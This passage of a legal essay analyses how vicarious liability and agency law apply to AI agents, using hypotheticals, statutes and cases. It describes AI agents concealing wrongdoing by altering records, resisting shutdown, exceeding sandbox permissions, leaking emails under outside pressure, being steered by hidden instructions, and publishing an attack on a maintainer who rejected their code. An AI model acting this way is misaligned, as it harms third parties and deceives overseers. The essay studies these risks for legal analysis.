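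Yao argues that a general request for meetings should not authorize a five-figure commitment. Heyneman would be responsible for the sponsorship only if he had controlled or knowingly approved that way of getting to Davos. If the software had no spending cap and did not ask for confirmation, its developer, deployer or tool provider might be liable.

This result seems sensible, but the contractor rule does not produce it. Yao stresses that a user like Heyneman does not select the contacts, the messages or the negotiating position, but the rule depends on whether he had the right to control them, not on whether he did. Whether Heyneman had that right depends on the product. Yao notes that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex can require approval before certain actions, so their users can control individual steps even if they choose not to. If Heyneman could have told his AI agent to show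 him every message before sending it, the test would favor employee status. Yao's comparison would be much stronger if the product gave him no way to do this.

The contractor rule also does not transfer liability to the developer. It relieves the client because the contractor is liable, and here the contractor is software that cannot pay. Yao compares the developer to someone who supplies a contractor with dangerous tools and no safeguards. Such a supplier is liable for its own carelessness or for a defective product. Yao's summary of the Davos case lists "design defect" next to the control test. A developer that had installed reasonable safeguards could therefore escape liability, and the contractor rule would not make anyone else liable instead.

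Yao would also reduce the protection of a user who knowingly gave the AI agent blanket authority to make payments, because that user may have been negligent. This is sensible, but it reverses the contractor rule, under which a client who leaves more decisions to the contractor is less likely to be liable.

Davos is a poor test of the rule because nobody was injured and the dispute was about a promised payment. Whether a promise binds the principal depends on the legal agent's authority, not on employee status. An attorney can settle a client's case without being the client's employee, and a shop clerk's job does not include the authority to sell the shop. *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), an overview by the law firm Baker McKenzie, cites a federal statute on electronic signatures. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent made it, provided that the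 agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. For a deal like the Davos sponsorship, an American court would ask what Heyneman had authorized and what he had led the other side to believe.

### A cart accident under the ten factors

An accident that injures a stranger is a better test case. Suppose a warehouse rents an AI agent from a vendor to dispatch driverless carts. The agent normally chooses the routes, but the warehouse owns the carts, and its manager can close aisles, change routes and stop any cart. The agent sends a cart across a loading bay, where it hits a visiting truck driver. The driver loses $100,000 in medical costs and wages. A careful human dispatcher would have held the cart back. The warehouse and the vendor both took reasonable care, and the product has no legal defect.

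| Factor | At the warehouse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Control under the agreement | The manager may change any route or stop any cart | Employee |
| (b) Separate trade | Software cannot have a business of its own | Meaningless |
| (c) Local custom | Human dispatchers usually work under a manager | Employee |
| (d) Skill | Coordinating dozens of carts at once takes great skill | Contractor |
| (e) Tools and workplace | The warehouse supplies the carts and the building, though the vendor supplies the servers | Employee |
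| (f) Duration | The rental has no fixed end | Employee |
| (g) Pay | The AI agent earns nothing, and the rental fee goes to the vendor | Meaningless |
| (h) Regular business | Moving goods is what the warehouse does | Employee |
| (i) Belief | The AI agent has no belief about its legal status | Meaningless |
| (j) Hirer's status | The warehouse is a business | Employee |

Six factors favor employee status and one favors contractor status. A court doesn't simply count factors, but the manager's power over the routes makes this a fairly easy case for Lior's conclusion. Separate trade, pay and belief are meaningless factors for software. For a human worker, the first two help show whether the worker is in business independently, and belief shows whether both sides understood the arrangement that way. Without these factors, a court can still use the test to measure the hirer's control over software,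 but the test loses much of its ability to identify an independent business.

The label determines whether the driver collects anything. The table compares the AI agent with human dispatchers who made the same mistake.

| Dispatcher | Driver can collect from the warehouse | Driver can collect from the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | $100,000 | Up to $100,000, if the employee can pay |
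| Insured dispatching firm, as contractor | $0 | $100,000 |
| AI agent, as employee | $100,000 | $0 |
| AI agent, as contractor | $0 | $0 |

The driver can recover the loss only once, so the human employee's liability just gives the driver a second party to collect from. If the AI agent counts as a legal agent but not an employee, like an attorney, the result for the driver is the same as if it were a contractor.

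An exception to the contractor rule might still help the driver. In a state where the warehouse has a nondelegable duty to keep its premises safe for visitors, the driver could recover from the warehouse whether the AI agent is classed as an employee or a contractor. Claims against the warehouse for carelessly choosing or supervising the agent, and against the vendor for a defective product, would fail on these facts. The gap in liability appears when the software makes a mistake but no person or company was careless.

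### A false email sent in the warehouse's name

Suppose the AI agent also handles the warehouse's correspondence. Using the warehouse's email address, it falsely tells three other companies that a pallet supplier forges its safety certificates, and the companies cancel their orders. A careful employee would have checked the claim first.

The supplier can argue that the AI agent had apparent authority. The warehouse gave it a company address and let it write to business partners, so the recipients had good reason to think it spoke for the warehouse. If software can be a legal agent and commit a tort, the warehouse could be liable for the defamation even if the AI agent resembled a contractor. The argument would be weaker if the vendor had sent the message from its own address as an automated industry report, because recipients would have had less reason to attribute it to the warehouse.

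### Autonomy without assets

The main difficulty is that the more an AI agent decides for itself, the more easily its deployer can deny having a right to control it. Suppose the vendor sells two versions of its software. One lets the warehouse manager change routes and stop carts, while the other accepts only a daily delivery target. The second version makes the warehouse look more like a contractor's client. This gives the warehouse a reason to buy that version if it wants to limit its liability, even though nobody in the building could then stop a cart heading toward a driver.

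Under the common law, a hirer who neglects to supervise can still be an employer, because an unused right to control still counts. The common law is less helpful when the hirer never acquires that right. The driver could argue that the warehouse was careless to buy carts without a stop button, and might well win. But the driver would then have to prove the warehouse's own fault, which respondeat superior was supposed to make unnecessary.

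The usual reason for not holding a hirer liable for a contractor's acts is that the contractor is a separate business able to bear its own risks. That reason does not apply to an AI agent, which can have as much discretion as an independent firm but has no money to pay for harm it causes.

British law on self-driving vehicles shows that a rule can relieve the user of responsibility and place it on someone else. The policy group interface describes how the law shifts responsibility from drivers to manufacturers and software developers as vehicles become more autonomous. The contractor rule also relieves the warehouse of responsibility, but it does not make the vendor responsible instead.

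Courts could close the gap by holding that software is never an independent contractor because it is never in business for itself. A company using an AI agent for its work would then be liable for the agent's torts even if it had little control over individual decisions. The warehouse can still decide whether to use the AI agent, how many carts to run and whether visitors may enter the loading bay, which is a reply to the objection that this rule would punish companies for accidents they could not prevent. Lior points out that strict liability gives a principal a reason to consider how much of an activity to carry on, while negligence law mostly concerns whether the principal carried it on carefully. Under strict liability, even a warehouse with excellent safeguards would have a reason to run fewer carts during visiting hours.

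This seems the best answer for businesses, though it is a new rule based on the software's lack of assets rather than an ordinary application of the ten factors. It is harder to justify for someone like Heyneman, who may have no insurance and little idea of what the product can do.

### California's bar on the autonomy defense

California has dealt with part of the problem through AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still raise other affirmative defenses, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

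In California, then, the warehouse could not avoid liability by arguing that the AI agent sent the cart on its own initiative. A court would have good reason to reject an argument that the agent was like a contractor, and therefore solely responsible, because it chose its own route. That argument may amount to the same forbidden defense.

The warehouse could instead deny that it had a right to control the routes. The driver's respondeat superior claim requires an employment relationship, so this denial would dispute part of the driver's case without asserting that the AI caused the accident autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, supports this distinction by explaining that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims and that defendants may present evidence in reply. Business groups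 had feared that the bill would exclude relevant evidence about AI systems, and the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records later amendments clarifying which defenses and evidence remained available.

AB 316 is therefore better read as blocking the contractor argument when it is only a way of blaming the software, not as making every AI agent an employee. The warehouse could still blame the vendor, which is clearly another "person or entity". But it should not be able to assign a share of fault to the AI agent by calling the software an entity, since that would bring back the defense the statute forbids.

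The statute does not create strict liability, as *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes. If the warehouse and the vendor were both careful, and no court would apply respondeat superior to software, the driver might collect nothing.

### Whether liability would deter the AI agent

Even a rule that always made the warehouse pay might not make the AI agent behave better. Cullen O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 4* (2022) considers an AI agent that can reason about liability and tries to benefit its principal. Such an agent would want to avoid lawsuits against the principal, but it could do this by obeying the law or by hiding what it had done.

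For example, suppose that sending a cart through a crowded bay would save the warehouse $20,000 but cause $100,000 in injuries. An AI agent concerned only with the warehouse's finances would hold the cart back if the warehouse were certain to pay. But if the agent could alter the records so that the warehouse had only a 10 percent chance of paying, the expected liability would fall to $10,000, less than the savings, and the agent would send the cart. Concealment lowers the expected cost of breaking the law, but the act is still illegal. O'Keefe therefore prefers AI agents that refuse to break the law, even if no one would find out.

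O'Keefe adds that vicarious liability alone would constrain an AI agent less than a human employee, who can also be sued personally. And if an AI agent can tell whether an action would be a tort, having it avoid torts seems simpler than having it estimate what they would cost its principal.

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) proposes imposing legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. An agent's breach of those duties would supply the tort that respondeat superior requires. The alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, but O'Keefe expects that comparison to become harder as AI agents do things no person can do, such as dealing with hundreds of people at the same time. The warehouse case already has a mild form of this problem, because no human dispatcher could steer dozens of carts at once. A jury can still decide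 that nobody should send a cart toward a visible person, but it might struggle to judge an accident caused by the combined timing of forty carts.

Liability could still influence the warehouse. To avoid a $100,000 judgment, it could install barriers, keep records that the AI agent cannot alter, or choose another product. O'Keefe accepts that giving principals reasons to constrain their AI agents may be valuable. But those precautions work only if the warehouse can detect what the AI agent is doing, and a warehouse has less reason to pay for precautions if it expects accidents to go undetected.

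## Which company is the employer, and when the AI agent has left its task

If an AI agent is called an employee, several companies may qualify as its employer, so an injured person still has to work out whom to sue. The warehouse was an easy case because one manager could change any route and stop any cart. Often, though, one company trains the model, another builds a product on it, a third deploys the product, and someone else types the request.

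*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes control over an AI agent as a stack of layers. The main layers are as follows.

| Party | What it controls | Power over a single action |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's general behavior, through training and updates | Little, since an update usually changes every copy |
| Vendor | The built-in instructions and the available tools | Some, if it monitors customers' tasks or can block a tool |
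| Deployer | The purpose, the permissions and the off switch | A lot, if somebody is watching |
| User | The request | Some, by rewording or canceling it |

One company or person can have several of these roles. A firm that trains a model and sells its own coding agent is both developer and vendor, and Heyneman was both deployer and user when his AI agent negotiated with people in Davos. The user may also have less power than they seem to. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of the same argument, points out that a vendor's instructions override the user's for reasons of safety and security.

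### Lior's answer: whoever can best supervise

Lior compares two ways to identify the principal. Israel's agency statute emphasizes the mission, so the principal is whoever sent the legal agent on it. The American definition emphasizes the continuing relationship and the power to direct. Lior prefers the American definition because an AI system serves continuously instead of running a single errand. Under that definition, the principal is whoever can best monitor, supervise and guide the system, and can decide whether to pay for better training or for accidents.

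The principal has to be identified case by case. Lior opposes a statute naming the principal in advance, and expects it to be the designer or manufacturer at first, then the owner or operator as the technology spreads. If a hacker takes over the system, the hacker is the principal for that occasion. But hackers are hard to find and owners can do little to keep them out, so Lior would hold the designer, programmer or manufacturer liable.

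The main example is a 2016 accident in which a 300-pound security robot ran over a small child at a California shopping center. Lior assumes the mall owns the robot, chooses its patrol route and can monitor it remotely, which makes the mall the principal. If the designer knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software, the designer is also a principal, because the mall could not have fixed the malfunction.

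Both would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole loss from either. If the child's injuries cost $100,000 and the designer is bankrupt, the mall pays the full $100,000. If both are solvent, they can dispute between themselves how much each should pay.

Joint liability helps victims, who cannot see what happened within the supply chain. But the example does not show that agency law is needed, because a designer that knows about a dangerous fault and does not fix it is negligent anyway. A harder case would be a designer that did nothing wrong but could have overridden the robot.

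The legal authorities for joint liability are also weak. Lior relies on rules about principals who appoint a legal agent together, but the companies behind an AI agent usually just sell to one another. The Louisiana and French provisions in the article make joint principals liable to the legal agent, not to a third party the agent injures.

### Workers shared between firms

The law on borrowed servants is a closer comparison. Suppose a company rents out a crane with its driver, and the driver drops a load on a passerby at the customer's building site. The crane company pays the driver and can fire him, while the customer tells him what to lift and where to put it. Under section 227 of the Second Restatement of Agency, a worker whom one employer lends to another may become the borrower's servant for that work. Courts traditionally picked one of the two firms as the employer, usually by asking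 which had the right to control the act that caused the injury. Under the comments to the Third Restatement, liability should fall on the firm better placed to prevent the injury, which is close to Lior's test.

Courts can sometimes hold two companies liable for the same worker's act. In *Viasystems* (2005), contractors were installing air conditioning in an English factory. One firm had supplied a fitter and his assistant to another firm, whose own fitter was supervising the job. The assistant crawled through some ducting, broke part of the sprinkler system and flooded the factory. Both fitters were there and could have stopped him. The Court of Appeal held both firms vicariously liable and divided the loss equally, although English courts had long assumed that only one employer could be liable in such a case. Section 226 of the Second Restatement similarly allows one person to serve two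 masters in a single act, if serving one does not mean abandoning the other.

*Viasystems* fits well when a deployer and a vendor both supervise the AI agent while it works. If the mall's guards can stop the robot and the vendor's staff watch the same patrol from a control room, the mall and the vendor each resemble one of the two firms. The case fits less well for a developer that finished training the model months earlier. That developer looks more like the trade school that taught the assistant his job, although a developer, unlike a school, can release an update that changes how all its agents behave overnight.

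A sensible starting point would be to treat the deployer as the employer, and the vendor as one too if it kept the power to intervene in the particular task. The developer would still be liable for its own negligence or a defective product. But under this approach, a vendor could avoid becoming an employer by giving up live monitoring, even when monitoring would make the robot safer.

### Objections to naming an employer

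Cheong and colleagues think there is a more basic problem than choosing which company is the employer. Agency law assumes one principal and one legal agent, whom outsiders can influence only by persuasion or payment. An AI agent's provider, however, shapes its reasoning through training and filtering, and outsiders can shape it too by hiding instructions in a document the AI agent reads. In one study Cheong and colleagues cite, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner called the request urgent.

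This is a strong objection to expecting undivided loyalty from an AI agent, but a weaker one to respondeat superior, which does not require that only one party influence the worker. A clerk's parents, teachers and former employers all shaped how the clerk works, and the shop is still liable because it has the right to control the work now. Cheong and colleagues accept the intuition behind the doctrine, that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. They would apply it through separate duties for each kind of company, strict liability for some harms, and presumptions against defendants that hold the evidence.

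*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from interface, proposes using an AI agent's autonomy to decide who is liable. It defines five levels based on how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what outside tools it can reach. At levels 1 and 2, the agent performs narrow tasks under close oversight, and liability stays largely with the user. At level 5, the agent chooses and carries out tasks with minimal human involvement, and developers bear more of the liability. The brief is inconsistent about level 3. In the summary, responsibility starts moving toward developers at that level, but in a later passage the user is still in charge.

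Soder and colleagues group everyone who builds the model or the software around it as "developers" and would often hold them jointly responsible, so a victim would not have to work out which of them caused the problem. But the scheme has no separate category for deployers. The mall would presumably count as a user, and would become less responsible as the robot became more autonomous, even if its guards could still switch the robot off. The brief partly addresses this by suggesting that override features could make users responsible again if they are able and required to intervene. With that exception in place, the deployer's actual controls matter more than the robot's level of autonomy.

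Both proposals assume that a court knows which AI agent did the damage. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical homeowner who lets an AI agent speed up the internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Months later, the FBI reports that the home has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the program that approved the connection. A court can't usefully ask who had the right to control the AI agent until someone can identify which agent acted and for whom.

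Their solution is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its acts would need a digital certificate traceable to the registered owners, who would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

An A-corp with enough money would remove the main objection to treating AI agents as independent contractors, because the victim could collect from the contractor. If the A-corp had no money, the victim could not collect, as with the electrical firm that owns one van, so the proposal needs capital or insurance requirements to protect strangers. Certificates are also better suited to contracts than to accidents, because a supplier can refuse an order that lacks one, but a pedestrian hit by an uncertified robot has no such choice. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption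 will not be enough and discuss legal mandates.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the best-known American case about AI and agency law, the alleged agent is a company, Workday, rather than its software. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed Mobley to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward.

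The alleged legal agent is therefore Workday, which can sign contracts and pay damages. The court did not hold that software can be a legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes the same arrangement using an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI to pitch authors' manuscripts. LitAI represents the author, and the software is its tool.

Agency in *Mobley* brings the vendor within a statute that would otherwise cover only its customers, whereas in respondeat superior it makes an employer liable for a worker's tort. The case is useful authority for suing vendors that take over a customer's decisions, but it does not settle whether the customer must pay for the software's mistakes.

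The case is still at an early stage on the merits. In May 2025, the court preliminarily certified a group of age-discrimination claimants, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law, finding that Workday's headquarters in the state gave those claims a sufficient basis, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On November 10, 2026, Workday moved to break up the age-discrimination group and opposed certification of wider classes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on March 9, 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

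In its latest filings, Workday relies on the division of control, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It adds that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. If this is right, who controlled a rejection may differ from one employer to the next. In a similar example from Lior, a company that chose the measures used by a hiring algorithm is the sole principal, but if the algorithm's creators built the measures in, the company shares responsibility with them.

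### Scope of employment

Even when it is clear which company is the employer, that company is not liable for everything an employee does. Under section 228 of the Second Restatement, conduct is within the scope of employment only if it is the kind of work the employee was hired to do, happens substantially within the authorized time and place, and is motivated at least partly by a purpose to serve the employer. If the employee intentionally uses force, the employer must also have had some reason to expect it.

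Section 229 lists factors for deciding whether an unauthorized act is close enough to the job. They include how similar the act is to authorized work, whether employees commonly do such things, whether the employer supplied the means, and whether the act is a serious crime. Under section 229(2)(f), courts also consider whether the employer had reason to expect such an act.

Section 7.07(2) of the Third Restatement drops the separate requirements of time and place, which fit poorly with people who work from home or on the road. Employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue an "independent course of conduct" that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

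Lawyers call a small departure from the job a detour and a large one a frolic. The second term comes from an English judge's remark in 1834 about a servant "on a frolic of his own". A delivery driver who goes two streets out of the way for coffee is on a detour, and the employer is still liable if the driver hits someone. A driver who takes the van to another city to see a friend is on a frolic, and the injured person can usually claim only from the driver.

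### A frolic, or too much loyalty

Yao applies this distinction to AI agents that drift, meaning they replace the user's goal with another without checking. Such an agent is on a "computational frolic", so the user is no longer vicariously liable. The developer is instead liable for a defective design, because the design allowed the agent to abandon its task without asking.

Yao would have courts distinguish drift from a bad method by reading the log of the AI agent's instructions, subgoals and tool use. If a chain of steps connects the harmful act to the user's goal, the agent has only chosen a bad method, and the control test applies. If there is no such chain, or the log shows a new final aim that the user never saw, the agent is on a frolic.

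Yao's main example is a companion chatbot that gradually begins encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm. Product liability is a natural basis for a claim over that harm, but the frolic rule adds little, because the user is the victim and nobody is trying to make the user pay. The rule matters when a stranger is hurt. As under the contractor rule, the stranger then collects nothing without proving a design defect.

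Lior argues the opposite, that if an AI system has no life outside its work, it cannot pursue a purpose of its own, and everything it does is within the scope of employment. Lior describes its typical fault as "excessive loyalty", which leads it to take an assignment to bizarre extremes. For example, humanoid robots told to touch the left ear with the right hand tried to reach it through the head.

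*Agents Aren't Agents* also finds it more natural to treat every deviation as within the scope, but would make the provider pay. Arbel and colleagues point out that training can produce goals that neither the creator nor the user wanted, which is a reason to doubt Lior's premise. An AI agent that resists shutdown may be trying too hard to finish its task or protecting a goal that nobody gave it, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

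The Restatements' references to purpose make it harder to decide when an AI agent has left its task. If software has no intentions, it never intends to serve the employer, so all its acts would fall outside the scope of employment under section 228. But it also has no private purpose, which suggests that none of its acts are a frolic. A court would do better to ask whether the act looks, from the outside, like a bad way of doing the assigned job.

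### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

An incident in February 2026 shows how much depends on this choice. After the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected code from an AI coding agent, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. According to Yao, the agent's operator had given it broad freedom to find bugs, propose changes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and blog. The operator used minimal prompts and did not review the post before it appeared. Suppose the post contained false statements of fact that would make a human author liable for defamation.

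The operator could argue that it set up a programming assistant, and that a personal vendetta is a frolic. But blogging was part of the job, the AI agent used the channels it had been given, and the dispute arose directly from its assigned work. A human employee who smeared a gatekeeper to get the company's code accepted would probably be acting at least partly for the company, though one who did it purely out of wounded pride might not be.

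Under Yao's test, the answer could depend on what the log shows the AI agent was planning. Publishing criticism to make the project reconsider the code would be a bad means to an authorized end, but punishing Shambaugh after giving up on the code would be a new end. Yao considers the incident in parts rather than classifying all of it as a frolic: the operator authorized the general task, the agent drifted toward a new goal when it wrote the attack, and publication without confirmation raises a question of design. The operator could still be liable, depending on how much autonomy it knowingly granted and whether it ignored warning signs.

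Relying on the log is risky, however. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments in which models' written reasoning omitted the features that had influenced their answers. Shambaugh's claim against the operator should not depend on whether the software wrote "persuade" or "punish" before publishing the same post.

Under Lior's simpler approach, the principal is liable because its AI agent went too far in trying to get its code accepted. That result seems right on the reported facts, but because the post was connected to the assigned work, not because software can never leave its task. If the same AI agent had emptied a stranger's bank account for no reason connected with programming, the argument for holding the operator vicariously liable would be much weaker.

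### Whether such departures are expectable

*Bushey v. United States* (1968) suggests a way to decide these cases without looking for a motive. A Coast Guard seaman returning drunk from shore leave opened valves on a drydock and damaged it. He was not trying to serve the government, but the federal appeals court held the government liable because harm from returning seamen was a risk characteristic of its activity. Cheong and colleagues cite the case to show that scope of employment depends on human failings that software lacks. The case can also support the opposite conclusion, because AI agents have characteristic failings of their own, such as exceeding their permissions.

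Tests can measure how often this happens. For example, a developer might test its model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine it, and publish the finding that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3 percent of scenarios.

That would give a deployer reason to expect that an AI agent with weak restrictions will sometimes exceed them. But the testers had weakened the sandbox on purpose, so it would not mean that 30 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks will end this way. The figure would also be weak evidence about the risk of defamation, because section 229(2)(f) refers to "such an act", and using a forbidden password is quite different from attacking a critic in a blog post. Shambaugh would have a better argument from the operator's own choices, since anyone who lets software argue with strangers and publish posts without review has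 reason to expect an offensive one.

A departure should not fall outside the scope of employment only because it is rare. Careful clerks rarely drop boxes on customers, but dropping boxes is still a risk of employing clerks. If courts treated rarity as an excuse, the few people injured by a safer model would have a weaker claim. Measured rates are more useful for identifying the kinds of departure that a deployer should expect. The phrase "reason to expect" means that a deployer could not avoid this factor by declining to read the developer's test results.
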